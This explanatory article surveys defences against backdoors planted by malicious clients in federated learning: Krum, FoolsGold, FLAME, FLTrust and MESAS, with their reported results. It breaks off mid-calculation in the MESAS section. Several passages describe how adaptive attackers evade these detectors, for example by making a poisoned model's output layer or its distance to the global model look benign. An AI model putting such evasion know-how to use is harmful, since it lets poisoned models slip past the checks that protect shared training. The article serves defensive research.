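# Detecting backdoored neural networks by comparing models with one another: MESAS, CrowdGuard and the limits of similarity tests

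## Federated learning, backdoors and the comparison of models

Federated learning trains one neural network on data that many parties hold and do not pool. Each party, or client, which may be a phone, hospital or company, trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends it to a central server, which combines the copies into a single model. Because the data stay with the clients, the server's operator cannot check what a copy learned from, and a dishonest client can return a copy with a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

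Some defences compare the models with each other or with a shared reference, on the assumption that a poisoned model will lie at an unusual distance. The simplest compute one or two distances. MESAS, the detector introduced in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023), uses six measures of a model's parameters. In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), the clients themselves compare the activity of the models' inner layers.

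### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. A model that predicts the next word on a keyboard learns best from what people actually type, but that text can include passwords and private messages, so they kept it on the phone and did the training there.

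Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks *n* clients, usually at random, and sends each of them the current global model *G*, which is in effect a long list of numbers (the parameters). Client *i* trains *G* further on its own data and arrives at a local model *Lᵢ*. It returns the update *Uᵢ* = *Lᵢ* − *G*, the change in every parameter. The server then adds the mean of the updates to the old model:

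*G*ₙₑw = *G* + (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, averages the clients' updates to produce a new model, from which the next round starts. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes it as the most used rule for combining updates. The original version gave more weight to clients with more data. Work on security usually gives every client the same weight because, as Rieger and colleagues point out, a malicious client could report a huge dataset to increase its influence.

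It is not obvious that averaging the parameters of neural networks should work. McMahan and colleagues tried it on pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network. Federated learning meets this second condition because every round begins from a common *G*.

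Starting from the same model also matters for comparison. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that the order of the neurons in a network is usually arbitrary, so two networks trained separately may compute much the same thing with their parameters in a different order. Subtracting one network's parameters from the other's would then tell us little. Copies of the same *G* that have been trained for only a few passes still correspond parameter by parameter, so their differences are meaningful.

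### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that averaging clients' updates leaves the global model vulnerable to backdoors. They trained an image classifier across 100 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately made the backdoor in the global model almost 100% effective without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The attack is so strong because a client controls its whole training process as well as its data, and can submit an update large enough to survive the averaging.

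In their running example, the model labels certain cars, such as those with a racing stripe, as birds. This is a semantic backdoor because the trigger is a feature of the scene, so nobody has to alter the image when the model is in use. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses a person wearing black sunglasses as the trigger. A pixel backdoor responds to a small pattern pasted into the image, and a label-swap backdoor makes the model classify every input of one class as another. Language models can also be backdoored. Krauß and Dmitrienko made a sentiment classifier mark sentences beginning with "Hey!" as negative.

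Two figures describe a model that may contain a backdoor:

- main-task accuracy = ordinary test inputs that the model gets right / all ordinary test inputs
- backdoor accuracy = triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's output / all triggered inputs

The attacker wants both to be high. Backdoor accuracy must be compared with a baseline, because a clean model also sometimes gives the attacker's output. If a tenth of the test images are birds and "bird" is the attacker's label, a model that ignores the trigger and labels everything correctly scores 10%. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, avoid this problem by counting only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's. Krauß and Dmitrienko call an attack successful when backdoor accuracy in the global model exceeds 60%, a threshold that is only a convention.

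Two further figures describe the strength of the attack. The poisoned-model rate is the share of models in a round that the attacker controls, and the poisoned-data rate is the share of an attacker's training samples that carry the trigger. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with a pixel trigger, the attacker controlled nine of twenty clients, a poisoned-model rate of 0.45. With no defence, a poisoned-data rate of 0.1 gave the global model a backdoor accuracy of 42.94%, and a rate of 0.3 raised it to 61.96%. At the rate of 0.3, the global model's main-task accuracy, measured on ordinary images, was 63.85%, slightly higher than the 63.57% for an average of the benign models alone.

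The number of attackers matters more than the literature on split triggers might suggest. Lian and colleagues set out to separate the effect of adding attackers from that of splitting one trigger among them, using 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every configuration where they measured it, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect.

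### Unequal data

Benign copies also differ from one another. If every client held a random sample of the same pool of data (the "IID" case, for independent and identically distributed), the local models would end up close together. But real clients hold different data, because people type differently and hospitals treat different patients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that local models trained on small, differing datasets drift away from the global model and perform poorly on their own. They add that the server should accept such models, since learning from unusual data is a large part of the reason for federated learning. A detector therefore has to distinguish poisoned models from benign ones that are unusual because of their client's data.

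Researchers simulate unequal ("non-IID") data in several ways. Rieger and colleagues describe a common scheme in which each client has a main label and a number *q* between 0 and 1 sets how far that label dominates. In the extreme case, a client holds only one label. Others divide the samples with a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a whole into random shares. The smaller its parameter α, the more uneven the shares tend to be. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used α = 0.9. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses α = 0.1, which makes the split much more uneven.

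Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that earlier evaluations mostly missed the hardest case, in which the data are skewed differently from client to client. When every client's data are skewed in a similar way, the benign local models still lie at similar distances from the global model, and a poisoned one can stand out. But the benign models' distances also vary when some clients lack labels that others have many examples of. A claim that a detector works on non-IID data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of skew was tested.

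### Why the server compares models, and why it needs a benign majority

The server would need triggered inputs to measure backdoor accuracy, but the attacker chooses the trigger and keeps it secret. Ordinary test data would be of limited help because a backdoor hardly changes main-task accuracy, and Krauß and Dmitrienko hold that a realistic server lacks even that data. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a server that has only the global model and the clients' updates, and doesn't know in advance how many clients are malicious.

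Some defences relax this. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gives the server a clean dataset of perhaps 1% to 4% of the total training data, and notes that a server with much more could train the model by itself. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* uses only ten clean images.

Comparing updates requires access to each one separately, which reduces participants' privacy unless the comparison runs somewhere the server's operator cannot look. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, lets the server combine the updates without inspecting any one of them, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that it also rules out looking for anomalies among them.

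Suppose the server does have the updates, and fourteen of twenty lie close together while six lie elsewhere. The distances alone don't show whether the six or the fourteen carry the backdoor. Most detectors rely on the benign majority assumption, which holds that more than half of the compared models are benign, and therefore treat the larger group as benign. *FedSurrogate* (2026) assumes a benign majority among all clients. *FAROS* (2026) assumes one among the clients selected in a given round, which is a stronger assumption because a random draw can give the attacker a majority in one round even when most clients overall are benign.

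The one-half limit has a theoretical basis in earlier work on distributed learning, which showed that once half or more of the participants are malicious, no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee of finding the model that best fits the honest ones. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) showed that the limit is lower when clients' data differ. They consider *n* clients, *f* of them malicious, and two separate groups of *f* clients each. The first group is malicious in one scenario and the second in the other, but the server receives the same information in both, so its model has to be good enough for both. Only *n* − 2*f* clients are honest in both scenarios, and that number falls to zero as *f* approaches half of *n*.

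To bring in unequal data, Allouah and colleagues look at the gradient of each honest client, which records how the error on that client's data responds to each parameter. They require that the mean squared distance of these gradients from their average *ḡ* stay below *C*² + *B*²‖*ḡ*‖², where *C* and *B* are constants and ‖*ḡ*‖ is the length of the average. *B* thus says how fast disagreement may grow with the average gradient. The malicious share must then satisfy

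*f* / *n* < 1 / (2 + *B*²)

With *B* = 0 the limit is one half. With *B* = 1 it is one third, so the method could tolerate six attackers among twenty clients, but not nine. The theorem concerns the fit to honest clients' data, which a backdoored model may also fit very well, so it does not directly limit backdoor detection. It does suggest that a bare majority of honest clients gives weaker protection when clients differ. *MARS* (2025) allows attackers to outnumber honest clients, so it cannot use the size of a group to decide which models are backdoored.

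### What to compare with what

Two measures of distance recur throughout this work. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

√((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …)

and the cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them,

1 − (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. Cosine distance is 0 for lists that point the same way, 1 for lists at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance reflects the size of a change, cosine distance its direction.

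A detector can apply these measures to each local model and the global model, as MESAS does, or to pairs of updates. The two choices are not equivalent, as a model with two parameters shows. Suppose the global model is (3, 4), which has length 5. A benign client submits the update (0.3, 0.4) and a malicious client submits (0.4, −0.3), so their local models are (3.3, 4.4) and (3.4, 3.7).

| | Benign update (0.3, 0.4) | Poisoned update (0.4, −0.3) | Poisoned update doubled (0.8, −0.6) |
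|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, local model to global model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cosine distance, local model to global model | 0 | about 0.005 | about 0.019 |
| Cosine distance to the benign update | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two clients' updates both have length 0.5, so they can't be distinguished by size alone. The angle between the poisoned model and the global model differs from the benign case by only about 0.005, and whether that is noticeable depends on how much benign models vary. The cosine distance between the two updates is 1, which means they are at right angles.

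The angle to the global model is small because one round changes a model only slightly. For an update at right angles to the model, the cosine distance is roughly half the square of the ratio of the update's length to the model's, here ½ × (0.5/5)² = 0.005. Doubling the poisoned update nearly quadruples this distance, to about 0.019, but does not change the angle between the updates. Enlarging an update to gain influence therefore makes an attacker more visible in the comparison with the global model, but not in a comparison of the updates' directions.

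Measuring the cosine distance between each local model and the global model can miss differences between updates. If the global model is (3, 4), the updates (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4) point in opposite directions, yet both produce local models at a cosine distance of 0 from the global model. The cosine distance between the two updates is 2. Comparing updates is not better in general, however, because benign clients with unequal data can also produce updates at wide angles to each other, and a detector that flags every wide angle will reject them.

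Limiting the size of an update is easier than judging its direction. *Covenant-72B* (2026), on a 72-billion-parameter language model trained over the internet by peers who could join without permission, describes scaling contributions relative to their median length so that no participant can dominate through magnitude alone. In the example above, this would undo the doubling but leave the original poisoned update unchanged.

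Parameters show only indirectly what a network does. A detector can instead feed the same inputs to all the models and compare their hidden-layer outputs, the numbers that an inner layer produces before the network gives its final answer. The server usually lacks suitable inputs but the clients have them, so CrowdGuard uses the clients. Rieger and colleagues reason that an attacker may be able to keep the final answers on ordinary inputs unchanged, but cannot install a backdoor without changing the behaviour of at least some neurons deeper in the network.

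Klabunde and colleagues note that two models can give similar answers while their inner layers differ, so comparing the inner layers may well reveal something that the answers do not show. For the same reason, a difference in the inner layers does not prove that a model will misbehave. Nor does high similarity on one set of inputs show that two models are similar in general, because unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences. A triggered image is such an input, and the clients who compare the models do not have one. The method therefore depends on the backdoor leaving some trace on clean data too.

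### Attackers who know the detector

Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to train the poisoned model to look normal to the detector. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested such an attacker in 2018, and the poisoned models evaded detectors that measured the cosine similarity between a submitted model and the global one. Krauß and Dmitrienko assume a stronger attacker, who can adapt to several measures at once.

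Designers of detectors count on a trade-off that Krauß and Dmitrienko call the adversarial dilemma. A backdoor has to change the model somewhere, so training it more strongly makes the model easier to detect, while working harder to make the model look normal may weaken the backdoor. In the two-parameter example, a poisoned update that matches the benign one in both length and direction is identical to it and therefore contains no backdoor.

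A real image network such as ResNet-18, used in many of these experiments, has around eleven million parameters in the version that Krauß and Dmitrienko describe. A detector that reduces them to one distance gives a vast number of different models the same score. Some of those models may well contain a working backdoor, which is presumably why a single cosine measure did so badly in 2018. Unequal data make the problem worse, because the detector has to accept a wider range of scores as normal to include the benign clients. The trade-off therefore has to be measured for each detector in experiments with a determined attacker. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences in federated learning, found failures in leading defences that earlier tests had not revealed, especially when attackers adapted their triggers and clients took part in a realistic pattern.

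## Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLTrust: detection by one or two distances

MESAS and CrowdGuard were designed to replace simpler defences, including Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLTrust. All four evaluate a client's update by its size, its direction or both. Krum and FLAME keep some updates and reject the rest, whereas FoolsGold and FLTrust give each update a weight in the average, which may be zero. The four defences make quite different assumptions about what a poisoned update looks like, so Krum can select updates that FoolsGold would discard in the same round.

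### Krum: closeness to other clients

Krum is the oldest of the four. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed it, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, to protect distributed training against Byzantine failures, not specifically against backdoors. In a Byzantine failure, a machine may return anything at all, because of a crash, a miscalculation or an attack. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a plain average cannot withstand even one such machine, since a participant who knows the other updates can always submit one that moves the average to any chosen point.

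A natural alternative is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. But two colluding attackers can defeat this rule, because one distant update shifts the average of the whole set, and an update placed at that average always has the smallest total. Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching for the most compact group of *n* − *f* updates, where *n* is the number of clients and *f* the number of malicious ones. The number of possible groups grows exponentially, so they settled on a cheaper rule that ignores distant updates:

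1. The server computes the squared Euclidean distance between every two updates.
2. For each client, it adds up the distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates. The sum is the client's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and ignores all the others.

The server has to choose *f* in advance.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and two of its seven clients are malicious, so that each score adds up 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 squared distances. If the benign updates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and both poisoned updates are 10, the benign update 3 scores 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and each poisoned one scores 0 + 25 + 36 = 61. The lowest score is 6, so Krum picks a benign update. If the benign clients instead hold very different data and submit 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, while both poisoned updates are 12, each poisoned update scores 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 and the best benign one scores 4 +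 4 + 16 = 24. Krum then picks a poisoned update, because the malicious clients agree with each other more closely than the benign ones do.

The proof that Krum works excludes this second case by assumption. It requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which holds here, but it also assumes that honest participants draw their examples independently from the same source, which clients with unequal data do not do. It further assumes that honest updates scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient. This condition is hardest to meet late in training, when gradients become short, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may then exploit the noise. The proof shows only that training approaches a point where the gradient is small, which does not rule out a backdoor. In the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard (2017) called Krum the first provably resilient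 algorithm for this kind of training, but that claim concerns convergence, so nothing later tests found about backdoors contradicts it.

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. A variant, *m*-Krum, repeats the selection *m* times, removing the winner each time, and averages the *m* winners. Its proof requires 2*f* + 2 < *n* − *m*, so with twenty clients and four attackers the proof covers at most nine winners. In Flower, a current software framework for federated learning, *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* implements a shortcut called Multi-Krum, which computes the scores once and selects the several updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left the proof for this shortcut open in 2017.

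### FoolsGold: similarity as a warning

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) considers an attacker who joins under many false identities, or sybils. In its first experiment, ten honest clients each held images of one handwritten digit, while the sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. With one sybil, the final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two it classified 96.2% that way. An attacker who can open accounts at will can control half the clients or more, so Fung and colleagues wanted a defence that needs neither a benign majority nor an estimate of *f*.

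They reasoned that honest clients hold different data and therefore pull the model in different directions, whereas sybils share one goal and submit similar updates. FoolsGold turns this into a weight for each client:

1. The server adds up all the updates a client has sent so far. Single updates are noisy, and the sum shows more clearly where the client is heading.
2. It computes the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between every two sums, with more weight on the parameters that matter most to the model's answers. In deep networks it compares only the output layer.
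3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client, *vᵢ*.
4. Where client *j* has a higher maximum than client *i*, it multiplies their similarity by *vᵢ* / *vⱼ* before judging *i*. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, and it protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
5. It sets the weight *αᵢ* to one minus the highest similarity that remains, and divides all weights by the largest, so that at least one client counts in full.
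6. It replaces each weight by *κ*(ln(*αᵢ* / (1 − *αᵢ*)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1. Then it multiplies every update by its weight and adds the results to the global model.

The logarithm pushes each client's weight close to all or nothing. With *κ* = 1, the value used in the FoolsGold experiments, a client loses all influence if its closest match has an adjusted similarity above about 0.62 and keeps full influence below about 0.38, provided that the largest weight in step 5 was already near 1. Without this stretching, enough sybils could overwhelm the model even if each had only a tiny weight.

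FoolsGold penalizes updates that resemble each other, while Krum favours them. If eleven benign updates are widely scattered and nine poisoned ones nearly coincide, Krum will tend to choose one of the nine, and FoolsGold will discard all nine. Krum has the advantage when the benign clients hold nearly the same data and there is only one attacker, because the honest updates resemble each other and the poisoned one is the outlier. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum removed honest clients when their data differed, even though it was configured with the exact number of sybils, and that FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker. They recommended running FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum set to *f* = 1. On handwritten digits, the combination stopped simultaneous attacks by a lone attacker and a group of five sybils, which neither method managed alone.

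FoolsGold assumes that poisoned updates resemble each other more than benign ones do. It worked even when honest clients held similar data: Fung and colleagues varied the overlap from none to complete, and the attack succeeded on less than 1% of its targets throughout. Random sampling during training made the honest updates differ, while the sybils' updates stayed similar because they shared the same wrong labels. FoolsGold also worked with 990 sybils and ten honest clients. On network-intrusion data, however, it wrongly penalised an honest client because its updates resembled the attacker's.

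Fung and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows the method and has enough sybils could defeat FoolsGold by keeping the similarity among them low. At a strict similarity limit, the attack needed at least ten sybils for every honest client whose data opposed it. The researchers also left out attacks that enlarge updates, reasoning that other defences deal with those.

### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

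An attacker controls both the direction and the length of a poisoned update, and Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, accepted that no filter would catch every one. They designed a filter for the poisoned models with the strongest effect and added two further steps to weaken whatever gets through:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every two local models.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the others as outliers. A group must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and the server rejects every model outside it.
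3. It measures the Euclidean distance from the global model to each local model, including the rejected ones, and takes the median, *S*. It shortens any accepted update longer than *S* to exactly that length.
4. It averages the accepted models and adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation *σ* = *λS*.

The factor *λ* comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides the influence of individual training records. It equals √(2 ln(1.25/*δ*)) / *ε*, where smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean stronger protection and more noise. *S* shrinks as training converges, so the noise shrinks too.

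Earlier clustering defences always divided the models into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removes benign models when there is no attack, and it can fail when the attacker plants several different backdoors, since some of the poisoned models may end up in the larger group. FLAME requires one majority group and treats every other model as an outlier, so it does not have to guess how many kinds of poisoned model there are. It needs a benign majority, and in its own paper's tests it failed once attackers exceeded half of the clients.

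Nguyen and colleagues describe the first step as comparing the directions of updates, which an attacker cannot change by scaling an update. However, their pseudocode compares whole local models, and the angles between those do change when the attacker scales an update, as in the two-parameter example above.

The other assumption is that a poisoned model close enough to join the majority group carries a backdoor weak enough for the noise to erase. The supporting proof covers linear models, and Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments for neural networks. One experiment used network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Noise alone had to reach a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor completely, which cut main-task accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and main-task accuracy stayed at 100%. In another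 test on the same data, the attackers varied their models to close the gap between poisoned and benign ones. The filter alone left backdoor accuracy at 100%, while the full procedure reduced it to 0% despite still missing most of the poisoned models.

The FLAME paper claims that its defence removes backdoors with a negligible effect on ordinary performance, whatever the attack strategy or data distribution. On CIFAR-10, against an attack that trains the poisoned model to stay close to benign ones, FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy from 81.9% to 0%, with main-task accuracy at 91.9%.

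### FLTrust: a reference the server trains itself

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argued that all comparisons among clients share a weakness, which is that any client might be malicious and the server has no fixed point from which to judge. They gave it one. The server's operator collects a small clean dataset, of about 100 examples, and the server uses it to train its own copy of the global model in every round. The resulting update, *U*₀, serves as the reference for the clients' updates:

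1. The trust score of client *i* is the cosine of the angle between *Uᵢ* and *U*₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
2. The server rescales every client's update to the length of *U*₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

As a formula, with the server applying the result in full,

*G*ₙₑw = *G* + Σ *tᵢ* (‖*U*₀‖ / ‖*Uᵢ*‖) *Uᵢ* / Σ *tᵢ*

where *tᵢ* is the trust score. The rescaling means that an attacker gains nothing by submitting a longer update. The reference itself stays out of the average, because it would have a trust score of 1 and could crowd out what the clients have learned from much more data.

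In the two-parameter example, the benign update was (0.3, 0.4) and the poisoned one (0.4, −0.3). If the server's own update is also (0.3, 0.4), the benign client has a trust score of 1 and the malicious client 0, and doubling the poisoned update has no effect. But if the server's few examples are unrepresentative and its update is (0.5, 0), the benign client scores 0.6 and the malicious one 0.8. So FLTrust replaces the assumption that most clients are benign with the assumption that the server's dataset is free of poison and doesn't differ too much from the clients' data as a whole. Cao and colleagues think that a company can usually collect such a dataset, and cite Google, which had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce one.

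The FLTrust paper reports that, with fewer than 100 clean examples and 40% to 60% of clients malicious, FLTrust trained models as accurate as plain averaging does without an attack. The paper also proves a limit on the damage for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that the error function has a single minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks, and that the clients and server all sample the same distribution. The adaptive attack, which was tuned to FLTrust, aimed to raise the model's overall error rate. The paper also tested a backdoor attack, but did not adapt it to the defence.

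### The 2023 comparison

Krauß and Dmitrienko ran all four defences against the same attacks. They started with the main experiment described earlier, in which nine of the twenty clients were attackers and the poisoned-data rate was 0.1. Each client held 256 CIFAR-10 images of every class, and the model, a ResNet-18, had already been trained for fifty benign rounds. Nine is the largest number of attackers that leaves a benign majority, but Krum's proof allows at most eight, because it requires twice the number of attackers plus two to be less than the number of clients.

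The table gives the global model's backdoor accuracy after the attacked round, in per cent. The second and third columns of figures are for attackers who adapted their models, and the last two are for clients with unequal data.

| Defence | Main experiment | Last layer made to look benign | Distance to global model made to look benign | Each client's data skewed towards one label | Data skewed differently from client to client |
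|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.94 | 63.54 | 83.74 | 63.66 | 77.37 |
| Krum | 83.53 | 93.14 | 89.90 | 5.27 | 89.07 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.05 | 93.83 | 95.80 | 13.11 | 89.55 |
| FoolsGold | 1.85 | 63.54 | 1.85 | 47.0 | 76.03 |
| FLAME | 79.17 | 88.80 | 84.53 | 50.34 | 79.17 |
| FLTrust | 23.08 | 45.54 | 74.71 | 8.40 | 81.61 |

In the main experiment, Krum and FLAME nearly doubled the backdoor accuracy they were supposed to reduce. They could do so because averaging all the models is already a weak defence, in which the eleven benign models dilute the nine poisoned ones. A filter reduces the poisoned share only if it rejects a larger fraction of the poisoned models than of the benign ones. If it rejects a larger fraction of the benign models, the poisoned share rises and the backdoor is diluted less.

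A simple clustering method in the same experiment used HDBSCAN on cosine distances, much like the first half of FLAME, and classified only 10% of the models correctly. From the error rates that Krauß and Dmitrienko report, it must have kept all nine poisoned models and rejected nine of the eleven benign ones. This raised the poisoned share of the average from 9 in 20 (45%) to 9 in 11 (82%), and backdoor accuracy rose to 74.62%. Krum makes a single client's model the new global model. Its backdoor accuracy of 83.53% is what one would expect if it picked a poisoned model, since the poisoned local models averaged 85.13%. Multi-Krum's 83.05% is almost the same as the 83.00% that results from averaging the nine poisoned models alone.

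Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute these failures to the distances, which did not reflect the pixel backdoor. FLAME also had to accept a majority of the twenty models, at least eleven, so it could avoid every poisoned model only by accepting all eleven benign ones. If it rejected even one unusual benign model, it had to accept a poisoned one. FLAME's later clipping and noise were evidently too weak to make up for a bad selection.

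FoolsGold removed all nine poisoned models. Its backdoor accuracy of 1.85% and main-task accuracy of 63.57% are exactly what results from averaging the eleven benign models alone. FLTrust cut backdoor accuracy to 23.08% and kept main-task accuracy at 63.49%, which is a respectable result, though Krauß and Dmitrienko object that it slows down training. Most trust scores, including those of benign clients, lay between 0.001 and 0.03, and they conclude that benign clients contributed too little. That does not quite follow, because in the original formula the server divides by the sum of the scores, so uniformly low scores cancel out. The slowdown more likely comes from rescaling every update to the length of one trained on 100 images. The low scores are still a concern because they suggest that even honest updates were nearly at right angles to the server's, which leaves little room to tell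 benign updates from poisoned ones.

### When the attacker adapts or the data are unequal

FoolsGold's perfect result depended on the output layer. When the attackers made that layer look like a benign model's and raised the poisoned-data rate to 0.3, backdoor accuracy rose to 63.54%, the same as with no defence. The backdoor lay in layers that FoolsGold does not compare. Fung and colleagues had restricted the comparison to the output layer because the inner layers are harder to interpret, and left those for future work.

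Backdoor accuracy under FLTrust rose from 23.08% to 74.71% when the attackers gave their models the same Euclidean distance to the global model as benign ones. The rise overstates how much less effective the defence became, because this attack was also far stronger, reaching 83.74% without a defence. The matched distance also cannot fully explain the rise, since FLTrust rescales every update to the same length. The altered training presumably changed the updates' directions as well. Without a defence, the attack also reduced main-task accuracy to 49.18%, about fourteen points below the average of the benign models, which a server with even a modest test set would have noticed.

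The original papers cover adaptive attackers, but each team tested only the ones it had thought of. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, regard any fixed, known measure as vulnerable to adaptive attackers.

Unequal data change the ranking more than adaptation does. When each client's data leaned towards one label, Krum removed the backdoor best of the four, reducing it to 5.27%, but it also reduced main-task accuracy from 64.02% to 49.88%. When the skew differed from client to client, none of the four helped much. FoolsGold came within two points of the undefended 77.37%, and the others were worse than no defence. Krum and Multi-Krum also reduced main-task accuracy to below 20%, compared with 38.72% for plain averaging. These results agree with the one-parameter example, in which scattered benign updates made the poisoned ones look like the consensus.

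Krauß and Dmitrienko ran these tests to support their own method, MESAS, which matched FoolsGold's 1.85% in the main experiment. They adapted or rewrote the code of the rival defences and chose the settings. Nguyen and colleagues were also supporting their own method, FLAME, when they compared it with Krum and FoolsGold two years earlier, and they too reimplemented the rival defences. Both teams found Krum worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, which makes that result more credible.

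Nguyen and colleagues measured a backdoor accuracy of 100% with FoolsGold on CIFAR-10, but Krauß and Dmitrienko measured 1.85%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute their result to the CIFAR-10 clients having equal data, and note that FoolsGold removed the backdoor completely on Reddit comments, where every client's data came from different users. But in Krauß and Dmitrienko's experiments, FoolsGold succeeded when clients held equal data and failed when their data differed most. Fung and colleagues had found that it worked in both cases. The distribution of the data cannot account for all three findings, so the kind of attack or the details of each implementation must matter a good deal.

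## MESAS: six parameter measures and repeated statistical tests

If a detector checks only one distance, an attacker has only one measure to imitate. MESAS, short for Metric-Cascades (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023), computes six measures for every layer of the network, so an attacker has to imitate all of them at once while keeping the backdoor working. The server needs no test data and trains no model of its own, but it relies on a benign majority in every round.

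### The six measures

MESAS compares each local model *L* with the global model *G* from which its training started. The update *U* = *L* − *G* is a list of changes *u*₁, *u*₂, …, one for each parameter. The six measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| COS | 1 − (*L* · *G*) / (‖*L*‖ ‖*G*‖) | the angle between the local and the global model |
| EUCL | ‖*L* − *G*‖ | the overall size of the change |
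| COUNT | the number of changes *uₖ* greater than 0 | how many parameters training increased |
| VAR | the mean of (*uₖ* − *ū*)², where *ū* is the average change | how unevenly the change is spread over the parameters |
| MIN | the smallest change to any one parameter | extreme values at the lower end |
| MAX | the largest change to any one parameter | extreme values at the upper end |

*L* · *G* stands for the sum of the products of corresponding parameters, as in the definition of cosine distance above.

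The other four measures detect differences that the two familiar distances, COS and EUCL, can miss. In the earlier two-parameter example, the updates (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4) are equally far from the global model by both distances, but COUNT is 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

VAR, MIN and MAX help when an attacker concentrates the change in a few parameters. Suppose a layer has four parameters, and one client changes them by (1, 1, 1, 1) while another changes them by (2, 0, 0, 0). Both updates have length 2, so EUCL is the same. But the concentrated update has a VAR of 0.75 and a MAX of 2, compared with 0 and 1 for the even update.

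The server computes the measures for each layer separately and for the model as a whole. A total over the whole model can hide a large change in a small layer. If a benign update has length 10 and one layer's part of it has length 0.5, doubling the change in that layer raises the total only to about 10.04, but doubles the layer's own EUCL value. Measuring every layer also avoids the weakness that defeated FoolsGold, which compared only the output layer.

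### How the tests sort the models

Each measure gives the server one number per client for each layer, and it then has to decide whether those numbers come from one group of clients or two. MESAS makes that decision with standard statistical tests, in a loop:

1. The server takes the values of one measure in one layer and finds their median. It notes how far each value lies from the median, and keeps the values below it apart from those above.
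2. It compares the two sides with three tests. A t-test compares the average distance from the median, Levene's test compares how much the distances vary, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares their whole distributions.
3. It also applies the three-sigma rule, which marks any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier.
4. If these checks point to a difference, it divides the models into two clusters and rejects the smaller one.
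5. It repeats the procedure with the remaining models until the checks find nothing more.

Each of the three tests produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples followed the same distribution. The server treats a p-value below a chosen threshold, the significance level, as a sign of poisoning.

The procedure starts from the median because an attacker who controls fewer than half of the models cannot move it outside the range of the benign values. If the benign values are spread roughly evenly around their centre, the two sides should look alike, and a group of poisoned models on one side will make that side extend further.

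An invented example shows the loop at work. Suppose eleven benign clients have EUCL values of 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.10, and nine poisoned models have values from 1.50 to 1.58, also in steps of 0.01. The median of the twenty values is 1.095. The ten values below it lie 0.05 away on average, and the ten above it 0.401 away. The t-test divides the difference between these averages by its estimated uncertainty:

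*t* = (0.401 − 0.050) / 0.0458 ≈ 7.7

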